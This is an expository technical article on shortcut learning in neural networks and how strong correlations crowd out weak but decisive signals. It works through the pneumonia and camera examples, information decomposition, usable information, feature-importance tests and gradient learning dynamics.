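# Shortcut learning in neural prediction: strong correlations and neglected weak signals

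## What a shortcut is and what it leaves out

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict from a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, instead of the pattern its designers intended it to use. A model trained to recognise cows may learn to detect grass, because most photographs of cows contain some, and then miss a cow on a beach. A model that has found one strong, valid signal may also fail to use a weaker one, even though the weaker signal would settle cases that the strong one cannot. Researchers have studied this related tendency less. Both tendencies result from how people train neural networks.

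A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input $x$, say the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. To train it, one collects $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$ (the target), and picks a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training then looks for weights that make the average loss small:

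$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how $L$ changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats. Information about the task enters only through the examples, the loss and the design of the network.

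The examples come from a training distribution, such as images taken at particular hospitals, with particular cameras, in particular years. Practitioners usually set aside a random part of the examples as a test set. Because the split is random, the test set follows the same distribution as the training set, and evaluating the model on it is called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"). The deployment distribution is the distribution of the data the model receives in use. It may differ from the training distribution, in which case the data are called out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.

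### Core features and spurious features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that predicts well on the training distribution but fails where the intended rule would still work. Much later work builds on this definition. In the paper's toy example, a network has to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A network can therefore solve the task by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. A standard fully connected network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places. No i.i.d. test could have distinguished the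 three rules. Nothing in the data marks shape as the right answer either, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on the observer.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is named after Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 20th century. Hans was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language.

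Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, put the idea in terms of probability. Split the input $z$ into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$. These names fit when

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

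where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "once one knows". During training the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks. In deployment it carries none. More loosely, a core feature keeps its relation to the target in deployment, while a spurious feature has that relation only in the training data.

Their own experiment illustrates the definition. They trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better at finding the lowest point of a given mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't change which algorithm wins, but it does change the model's inputs. The model's $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation in the target that it explained, fell from 0.85 on the original test functions to 0.23 on the stretched ones.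 A second model, given only inputs that stretching doesn't change, scored 0.45 on both. Since the correct answers were the same for both sets, the first model's drop must come from relying on something irrelevant. The cause of a drop is rarely this clear. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detectors of faked speech, points out that ordinary domain shift lowers the accuracy of almost any model, including one that learned the right features.

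The definition by conditional independence misses some shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a canonical case in which the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly, the spurious feature predicts them imperfectly, and the core feature is harder to learn. Given the core feature, the spurious feature adds no information about the label, so the definition's condition for training fails. Yet networks pick up spurious features in this kind of data. A likely reason is that a network partway through training has extracted only part of the core feature, and the spurious feature still adds information to that part.

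*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead treats a correlation as spurious or not depending on the task. Its running example is a classifier that uses the background to tell land birds from water birds. If the task is to recognise the bird from its appearance, the background is spurious, however strongly it correlates with the label. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since water birds do live near water. Others come from sampling, for instance when one photographer's signature appears on all the water birds and none of the land birds. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition.

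### An X-ray and a camera

The best-known medical case is a pneumonia detector. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the pooled test set, and a separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from those two sites.

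The model had learned something about lungs. Within Mount Sinai alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805, and within the National Institutes of Health it scored 0.733. Its result in Indiana is in line with those scores, so Geirhos and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they say it predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". What it gained by telling the hospitals apart did not carry over to Indiana. Zech and colleagues supported this with an experiment, using patient samples that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was distributed across the two hospitals. With a roughly tenfold difference, scores on the pooled test data rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

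A spurious feature can also be invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier can use those numbers to predict, well above chance, how the picture was compressed and what make of camera took it. Neither is obviously useful to an encoder trained to recognise objects. Stojnić and colleagues suspected that camera settings correlate with subject matter, with photographs of football, for example, tending to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

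To test this, they created an artificial correlation. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class of object, and varied the probability that a picture got its class's setting instead of a random one. At probability zero, the compression setting could be predicted from the trained network's output hardly better than chance. As the probability rose, the setting became easier to predict, and so did the camera make and aperture, which nobody had manipulated. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures and rose on test pictures with the same artificial correlation. A second experiment used real camera settings and captioned web images. The more closely camera settings matched subject in the training pictures, the more they interfered with recognition, though the results were less clear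 for how well the settings could be predicted from the encoder. This sensitivity can also be useful, since the more sensitive encoders were better at detecting AI-generated images.

### When nothing shifts

The pneumonia and camera models lose accuracy when deployment differs from training, but a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the two are identical. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour classifies almost every picture correctly but fails on polar bears. Shape would classify those correctly too, but it requires a more complicated rule. Suppose that polar bears are as common in deployment as in training. Colour is then a dominant signal, an input that alone removes most of the prediction error, rather than a spurious one. A network that uses only colour still misclassifies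 polar bears on every test set, including i.i.d. ones. Shape is the weak signal here, because it removes little further error on average once colour is in use, but it adds information that colour lacks. When a network relies on colour and neglects shape, the failure can be called "crowding out".

Shah and colleagues used artificial data with 50 input coordinates to show a simple input crowding out more accurate ones. On one coordinate, a single straight cut separates the two classes, except that a tenth of the examples fall in a zone where the coordinate doesn't indicate the class, so the best attainable accuracy from it is 95%. Each of the other 49 determines the class perfectly, but the classes alternate along it in seven bands. Fully connected networks reached between 94% and 95% on test data from the same distribution. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance,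 while scrambling all the banded ones made no difference. When Shah and colleagues deleted the simple coordinate and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the bands and scored 100%, so including a valid input had made the predictor worse. Because the data are artificial and the contrast between the coordinates is extreme, the experiment shows that crowding out can happen, but not how often it does in natural data.

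Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, used ordinary photographs to study simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to find simple functions of the input first or only. They explicitly set shortcuts aside by considering the case where training and test data share one distribution and every feature is relevant. After a few rounds of training, they picked out the examples the network was slow to fit, duplicated them once and restarted training. Test accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 and several other standard image collections. This evidence is indirect, since duplicating hard examples may help for more than one reason. They describe their work as the first to show that a weaker simplicity bias helps on data like the training data.

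Such a claim was still possible in 2024, which suggests how little attention crowding out had received, even though failures under shift already had their own surveys. The field's vocabulary also makes crowding out easier to overlook. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias as names under which researchers have studied spurious correlations. But a model can suffer from simplicity bias even when its data contain no spurious features.

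The difference matters in practice because the same cue can be a valid signal or a shortcut, depending on where the model is used. Cows mostly stand on grass, so if the model is used on pictures from the same farms as its training pictures, grass is a valid dominant signal. Errors on the occasional cow on concrete are then due to crowding out, and the sensible fix is to teach the model to use the cow's own features as well as the grass, since ignoring the grass would throw away good information. If the model is used on pictures from the seaside, grass is a shortcut, and the model should stop relying on it.

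### Why the average loss forbids neither

Sort the examples into groups $g$ by target and cue, so that cows on grass form one group and cows on beaches another. The average loss that Ye and colleagues write down then amounts to

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} P(g)\, L_g ,$$

with $P(g)$ the group's share of the training data and $L_g$ its mean loss. Suppose that 2% of the training pictures show cows on beaches. A rule that gets all of those wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 2%, and so does a rule whose mistakes fall evenly over all the groups. The average cannot separate them. Taking the largest $L_g$ in place of the sum would, at 100% against 2%, but one can only compute it with group labels, which ordinary training data lack.

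The formula also does not include the deployment distribution. When a shortcut meets the definition of Tanaka and colleagues, the training objective favours it, because the spurious feature adds information during training. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution will therefore generally use that feature. More data from the same source, or a better optimiser, would bring the network closer to the shortcut.

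With crowding out, the average loss still favours the better rule, at least given unlimited data. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best predictor with both signals beats the best one with only the dominant signal by exactly the weak signal's conditional information, which is the information it adds about the target once the dominant signal is known. But real training sets are finite, and large networks have enough weights to fit the examples the dominant signal gets wrong one at a time. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple coordinate could account for about 95% of the labels, yet the networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right while staying near 95% on the test set, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. Such a network has almost the same training loss as one that has learned the bands, which leaves gradient descent little error to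 correct. Nguyen and colleagues point out that, more generally, a network with more weights than examples has many solutions with zero training error, and some generalise better than others.

Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, then chose among the trained networks by their accuracy on held-out data. The selected networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone.

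## Signals that are weak on average and decisive in some cases

Information theory offers a way to measure how much one input tells about a target and how much a second input adds. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the target $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the input $X$. The mutual information between input and target is the amount by which knowing $X$ lowers the entropy, and the conditional information of a second input is the further reduction it brings once one knows the first:

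$$I(Y;X_1) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_1), \qquad I(Y;X_2\mid X_1) = H(Y\mid X_1) - H(Y\mid X_1,X_2).$$

Adding the two makes $H(Y\mid X_1)$ cancel, which gives the chain rule:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = I(Y;X_1) + I(Y;X_2\mid X_1).$$

In the artificial data of Shah and colleagues, a simple coordinate $X_1$ indicates the class for nine examples in ten, and a banded coordinate $X_2$ always determines it. If the two classes are equally common, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Knowing $X_1$ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about a tenth of the examples and none about the rest, so $I(Y;X_1)$ is 0.9 bits and $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$ is 0.1 bits. If $X_2$ is counted first, it provides the whole bit and $X_1$ adds nothing. The chain rule holds in either order, so it gives no unique way to divide the information between the inputs. In practice, training determines the order, because a network learns some inputs before others.

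### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

An input can tell a lot on its own and add nothing to what another input already tells. It can also tell nothing on its own and add a great deal. To separate these cases, Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the joint information into redundant information $R$, which both inputs supply, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one of them supplies, and synergistic information $S$, which appears only when one has both:

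$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \qquad I(Y;X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = R + U_2.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1) = U_2 + S$. The second input alone provides $R + U_2$ of information about $Y$. When the first input is already known, the second still adds $U_2$, along with the synergistic information $S$ but not the redundant information $R$.

The standard example of pure synergy is exclusive or (XOR). Toss two fair coins and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either coin alone leaves $Y$ at even odds, so $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$ are both zero, but together the coins determine $Y$, so $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$ is 1 bit. An analyst who screened inputs one at a time by their correlation with the target would discard both. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions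 a more natural case, sarcasm, in which a smile and a hostile tone of voice together mean something that neither means alone. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the target equals $X_1$ and a second input is a noisy copy of $X_1$. The copy predicts the target well but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

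The three equations contain four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy, and their definition rests on the fact that mutual information is itself an average over outcomes:

$$I(Y;X) = \sum_y p(y)\, I(Y{=}y;X).$$

The specific information $I(Y{=}y;X)$ is how much less surprising the outcome $y$ becomes, on average, when one knows $X$. Redundancy is the smaller of the two inputs' specific information about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. In one of their examples, the target has three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. The first input reveals whether the value is 2, and the second reveals whether it is 1. Both inputs supply 0.918 bits, so mutual information does not distinguish them, although they identify different values. Of the total of 1.585 bits, 0.585 are redundant, a third of a bit is unique to each input, and another third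 is synergistic.

Specific information also shows how an input can be weak on average but decisive in some cases. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when an outcome with a 1% probability is about to occur. The alarm supplies 6.64 bits about the outcome and 0.0145 bits about its absence. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.081 bits, less than a tenth of the information in a fair coin toss.

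Yang and colleagues argue that averages over a data set hide the same kind of variation between examples, since some need only one input and others need a combination. When they mixed examples of different types, separate models for each kind of input did badly on synergistic examples, which need both inputs, because each model saw only one. A single model trained on all the examples did worse than the alternatives when half of them were redundant.

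### A value model and its "context shortcut"

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, apply the chain rule directly to shortcut learning. They study reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Predicting how likely the model is to solve a problem saves computing time, because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. V0 makes this prediction from the text of the problem, $X$, and a record $\mathcal{C}$ of 256 earlier problems with the language model's success or failure on each. With $Y$ for success, the chain rule splits the information that the two inputs give about $Y$ into $I(Y;\mathcal{C})$, which the record provides on its own, and $I(Y;X\mid \mathcal{C})$, which the problem adds once the record is known. Zhang and colleagues call the first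 part "context shortcut" and the second "causal reasoning".

Whenever some language models are better than others, the mutual information $I(Y;\mathcal{C})$ is positive, so V0 can lower its loss without reading the problem. This is because entropy is highest at even odds. If one language model solves 80% of the problems, another solves 20%, and each supplies half the data, then predicting 50% every time gives an average loss of 1 bit per example, while predicting each model's own success rate gives 0.72 bits.

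"Shortcut" is a doubtful name for this term. A language model's record still predicts its success when V0 is in use, so it is a valid dominant signal. Zhang and colleagues themselves call such averages "valid components of the ground truth" in an appendix. Applying the chain rule in the other order would put the problem's general difficulty first and make that the "shortcut" instead. The proof also does not show that training stops at the record, since the lowest possible loss requires both inputs.

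Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training objectives suggests that V0 learned to use more than the record. They used AUC to measure how well V0 ranks problems for one fixed language model. A predictor that used only the record would give every problem the same score and get 0.5. V0 got 0.686 when trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss alone. Adding a ranking loss, which compares a solved and an unsolved problem under the same record so that anything depending on the record alone cancels out, raised the AUC to 0.705. The ranking loss on its own gave 0.578. Ordinary training was therefore already enough for V0 to learn most of what it learned about individual problems.

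### An event on one step in a hundred

A small forecasting example shows how much an average can hide. Take a series with mean 0 and variance 1 in which each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before. On 1% of steps, independently of everything else, an event such as an announced promotion shifts the next value up by 2:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.95\,y_t + 2\,(e_{t+1} - 0.01) + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

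Here $e$ is 1 on event steps and 0 otherwise, subtracting 0.01 keeps the mean at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The series has a variance of 1, of which the previous value contributes $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, the event contributes $2^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0396$, and the noise contributes the remaining 0.0579.

The best forecast from the history alone is $0.95\,y_t$, with a mean squared error of $1 - 0.9025 = 0.0975$. The best forecast that also uses the event has an error of 0.0579, which is the variance of the noise. On an event step the history-only forecast is too low by $2 \times 0.99 = 1.98$, apart from noise, so its mean squared error there is $1.98^2 + 0.0579 = 3.978$. On ordinary steps it is too high by 0.02, which adds only 0.0004 to the noise variance. Averaged over all steps, its error is $0.01 \times 3.978 + 0.99 \times 0.0583 = 0.0975$, as above.

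| Forecast uses | All steps | Ordinary steps | Event steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the series' mean | 1.000 | 0.961 | 4.881 |
| History | 0.0975 | 0.0583 | 3.978 |
| History and event | 0.0579 | 0.0579 | 0.0579 |

Knowing the event cuts the error on event steps by a factor of almost 70, but it raises the share of variance explained, a common measure of forecast quality, only from 90.3% to 94.2%. It removes 41% of the squared error left after using the history, but only about 9% of the absolute error with bell-shaped noise, because squaring gives the rare large misses much more weight.

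The two forecasters are also hard to compare on a short test set. A stretch of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no events, and without events the forecasters are almost impossible to tell apart. A stretch of 1,000 steps contains events at about ten steps, and nearly all the measured difference between the forecasters comes from those steps.

### Information that a model cannot extract

Mutual information does not depend on how hard a signal is to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an enemy's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Anyone without that power can learn almost nothing from them.

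Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction functions that are allowed, for example all linear models or all networks of a given design. They replace entropy by the lowest average logarithmic loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X),$$

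where $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If the family contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear forecasts with bell-shaped errors of fixed width, usable information becomes the reduction in squared error, so the 0.9025 and 0.0396 of the event example are themselves amounts of usable information. For a linear family the two coins of the XOR example carry none, even together.

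Computation can't add to ordinary mutual information, but it can add to usable information. Decryption does so, and so would giving the linear model a third input that indicates whether the coins match. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing data sets, makes the same point about hand-made features, which add no new information but can make existing information easier to use. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses a conditional version of usable information to estimate what an extra input adds to a baseline for a given kind of classifier. It compares a classifier that receives both with one that receives the baseline and zeros in place of the extra input. Xu and colleagues show that one can estimate usable information from samples with known error bounds if the family isn't too complex, whereas ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

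The definition refers to the best function in the family, which training may not find, so a trained network can neglect usable information. The networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the bands when the simple coordinate was present. They learned the banded rule once that coordinate was removed, which shows that they could represent it. A network may also ignore an input because the input adds nothing, or because no network of that design could read it. In all three cases the predictions don't depend on the input, so that observation alone doesn't identify the cause.

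### Testing whether a model uses an input

The simplest test removes the input from a trained model, usually by replacing it with zeros or a blank, and measures how much the error rises. A second test shuffles the input's values between examples, so that each value is still realistic but no longer related to the target. A third trains a new model without the input and compares it with the original. The three tests give the following results for the event example, with the event given to the forecaster as a flag.

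| Test | Forecaster that uses the flag | Forecaster that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag always set to "no event" | error rises by 0.040 | no change |
| Flag shuffled | error rises by 0.079 | no change |
| Retrained without the flag | error rises by 0.040 | no change |
| Error on event steps | 0.058 | 3.98 |

Shuffling gives twice the value of the other tests because it makes the forecaster both miss real events and react to false ones. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a formula that shows this doubling for linear models in general. A shuffling score therefore doesn't estimate what the model would lose if it had never had the input. More generally, each score measures reliance under one particular intervention, according to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for such tests.

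Hooker and Mentch's main objection is that when inputs depend on each other, shuffling one of them creates examples that could not occur. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates. In their simulation with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three other inputs with the same true weight, both for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and for neural networks. The pair often ranked above an input with a larger weight as well. When all the inputs were independent, the ranking was correct.

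Shuffling an input to measure its importance can make even an irrelevant input look important. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model to data in which two inputs were near copies of each other and both irrelevant to the target. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero on real data. Shuffling only one of the inputs made the term large, so both appeared important. A weak signal that is correlated with the dominant one can therefore seem to matter more than it does. One remedy is to draw the replacement values from the input's distribution conditional on the other inputs. Ewald and colleagues prove that a rise in error then implies that the input carries conditional information, but this method requires modeling that distribution first. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes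 several methods of this kind.

A result of zero is harder to interpret than a positive one. Ewald and colleagues give the example of an input that determines only how widely the target scatters, not its average. This input is informative, but the best forecast under squared error ignores it, so every replacement test gives zero. More often, the result is zero because the model has not learned to use the input. Results were close to zero in *Semantics or Structure?* (2026), where no replacement of the text given to three forecasting models changed their mean error by more than 0.16%.

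Retraining avoids impossible examples, and in theory it measures the right quantity. According to Ewald and colleagues, if the models with and without $X_2$ are both the best possible under the logarithmic loss, the difference between their losses equals $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$. Trained networks are seldom the best possible, though. If a network ignores the event flag, retraining it without the flag leaves the loss unchanged, just as it would if the flag were useless. Retraining can expose crowding out if one removes the dominant input, as Shah and colleagues did, or trains a model on the neglected input alone. The second approach fails for synergistic inputs such as the XOR coins.

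### Removal and retraining compared

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMTA*, ran both kinds of test on one system. MMTA is a benchmark of nine tasks that combine numerical series with images or video. Seven of the tasks also include text about the individual example. The system, TimeOmni-v, is a language model with an added component for reading numerical series, trained separately for each task. They score classification by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

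When they removed images or video from the finished system's input, its average F1 fell from 0.601 to 0.349. Removing the numerical series instead lowered it to 0.406. They interpret such a drop as a sign that the trained system relies on that input, which leaves open whether the task requires it. On a task of recognising 40 human actions from animated skeletons and body sensors, removing the video lowered the score from 0.343 to 0.006, whereas random guessing would get roughly 0.02. The system therefore didn't fall back on the sensors when the video was removed, but this is weak evidence of how well a system trained on the sensors alone would do.

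Zhang and colleagues retrained TimeOmni-v on every subset of the inputs for six of the nine tasks to measure what each input contributes. Removing inputs never improved results by more than 0.7%, unlike in the data of Shah and colleagues, where deleting the dominant input improved the predictor. On the three forecasting tasks, every reduced version had 19.7% to 81.4% more error than the full version.

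Neither test showed a benefit from vital signs on the hospital task, which is to predict death or discharge from chest X-rays, radiology reports and six vital signs. Retraining without the vital signs did not lower the score, and removing them from the finished system raised it slightly, from 0.602 to 0.615. But the mortality data include only 20 deaths among 150 patients, training and test sets combined. That is too few to reveal a signal that matters in a handful of cases, so vital signs may still help to predict death.

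The limits of retraining are clearer on the robot task, which is to classify what went wrong while a robot handled objects. A simple linear classifier that received only features of the numerical series beat the full TimeOmni-v system by about 8%, and so did one that received only features of the video. Either input alone therefore contained enough information to beat the full system, yet every reduced version of TimeOmni-v did worse than the full one. Those losses resulted from that network and its training, and they don't show that the task needs all the inputs.

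Removing an input can also improve a score. On a task of spotting mistakes in manual work, Qwen2.5-Omni, the language model on which TimeOmni-v is built, scored 0.257 with the numerical series and 0.481 without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the series effectively. Part of the gain may come from avoiding failed attempts. Without the component that TimeOmni-v adds, the series has to go into the prompt as a very long string of digits, and with the full input about a quarter of Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts on the task ran out of memory or gave an answer in the wrong format.

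### Scoring the decisive cases

The last row of the table for the event example can be used to distinguish an informative flag that the forecaster does not use from a useless one, which is impossible with any of these comparisons of average error. If the flag were useless, the forecaster's error would be about the same on flagged steps as on all the others. Instead, it is 3.98 on flagged steps and 0.058 on the others, so something happens on the flagged steps that the forecaster fails to predict. The direction of the errors shows whether the flag could have helped. The forecasts on flagged steps are nearly all too low by about 2, and a correction could remove that error. If the events had only made the series more erratic, the forecasts would have been too high on some steps and too low on others, and no forecast could have avoided those errors.

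This works only if one chooses the cases by their inputs, before looking at the errors. Picking the steps where a history-only forecaster did worst would also pick the steps with the largest random noise, and almost any other forecaster would look better there. One also has to keep scoring the ordinary cases, because a forecaster that assumed an event on every step would have an error of 0.058 on event steps and about 4.06 on the rest.

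Often nobody knows in advance in which cases a signal is decisive. One can then compare, for each example, the probabilities that a model with the input and a model without it assign to the right answer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this as the single-example version of usable information. Unlike the average, the score for a single example can be negative, which means that the model does better on that example without the input. These scores are noisy, but if the high-scoring examples share a recognisable feature of the input, one can test the group with that feature on new data.

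## Which features a network learns first

A forecaster may ignore an informative flag simply because training ended before it had learned to use the flag. Gradient descent learns different features at different speeds, and this already happens in a linear model. Take $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x_j$ with uncorrelated inputs of mean zero, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. Write $s_j^2$ for the variance of input $j$ and $w_j^*$ for its best weight. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_j$ is $s_j^2(w_j-w_j^*)$, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's error by the same factor. After $t$ steps,

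$$w_j(t)-w_j^* = (1-\eta s_j^2)^t\,\big(w_j(0)-w_j^*\big).$$

An input on a tenth of the scale has a hundredth of the variance, so the network takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn its weight. A larger learning rate can't make up for this, because the weight on the input with the largest variance diverges once $\eta$ exceeds $2/s_j^2$ for that input. How useful an input is doesn't affect how fast the network learns its weight. If the inputs are correlated, the same formula holds along the principal directions of the data, with the variance along each direction in place of $s_j^2$.

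In the earlier forecasting example, the series has a variance of 1, while the event flag, which is on for 1% of steps, has a variance of 0.0099. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, the weight on the history gets 99% of the way to its best value in 44 steps, while the weight on the flag takes about 4,650. At step 44, the flag's weight is 0.09, far from its best value of 2, and the mean squared error on event steps is 3.65, compared with 0.058 for the best forecast. In this model, dividing the flag by its standard deviation removes the delay.

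Very wide neural networks follow a similar law, with a kernel in place of the variances. The neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the prediction for another. In the limit of infinite width it stays constant during training. For squared loss, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the error along the kernel's $i$-th eigenvector as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ times its starting value, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values over the training examples. The network quickly learns a feature whose values match a pattern with a large eigenvalue, and it may need far longer for one that matches a pattern with a small eigenvalue. Standardising the inputs does not make these eigenvalues equal.

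### One feature after another

A second layer of weights can delay a feature even when all the inputs have the same variance. Suppose that each input passes through two weights in turn, so that its total weight is $\theta_j=u_jv_j$. The gradient for $u_j$ contains the factor $v_j$, and the reverse, so while both are close to zero neither moves much. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the two weights start out equal, then up to a rescaling of time

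$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=\theta_j(\lambda_j-\theta_j),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the covariance of input $j$ with the target. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate this equation from work published in 2014. It describes general two-layer linear networks too, but there $\theta_j$ is a singular value of the product of the weight matrices, which is the strength with which the network maps one direction of the input to one direction of the output.

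Each $\theta_j$ first grows exponentially at the rate $\lambda_j$, then levels off at $\lambda_j$. In the event example with standardised inputs, $\lambda_j$ is 0.95 for the history and 0.199 for the flag. If both total weights start at one millionth, the history reaches 90% of its final weight at time 17, and the flag reaches 10% at about time 50. For much of the time between, the mean squared error stays close to 0.0975, the error of the best forecast from history alone. Anyone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would get a forecaster that ignores events.

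Smaller starting weights make the plateau longer. Adding layers also spreads out the times at which the network learns the features, because with $L$ layers the first factor in the equation becomes $L\theta_j^{2-2/L}$, which is smaller than with fewer layers when $\theta_j$ is small. During a plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the loss has no slope although some directions lead further down. Researchers therefore call this kind of training saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A network that receives several kinds of input, such as images and text, can go through a plateau using only one of them, which is called a unimodal phase.

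Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extend this account to two-layer networks whose hidden units, or neurons, may be nonlinear. They start training from very small weights and divide the neurons into active ones, which contribute to the prediction, and dormant ones, whose contribution is close to zero. The active neurons leave a residual $r(x)=y(x)-f(x)$, the part of the target they do not explain. A dormant neuron with output $f_i(x)$ has the utility

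$$U_i=\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)\,r(x)\big].$$

During a plateau, each dormant neuron's weights turn in a direction that raises its utility and grow slowly, at a rate that depends on that utility. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together, the loss drops, and the smaller residual determines which neuron becomes active next.

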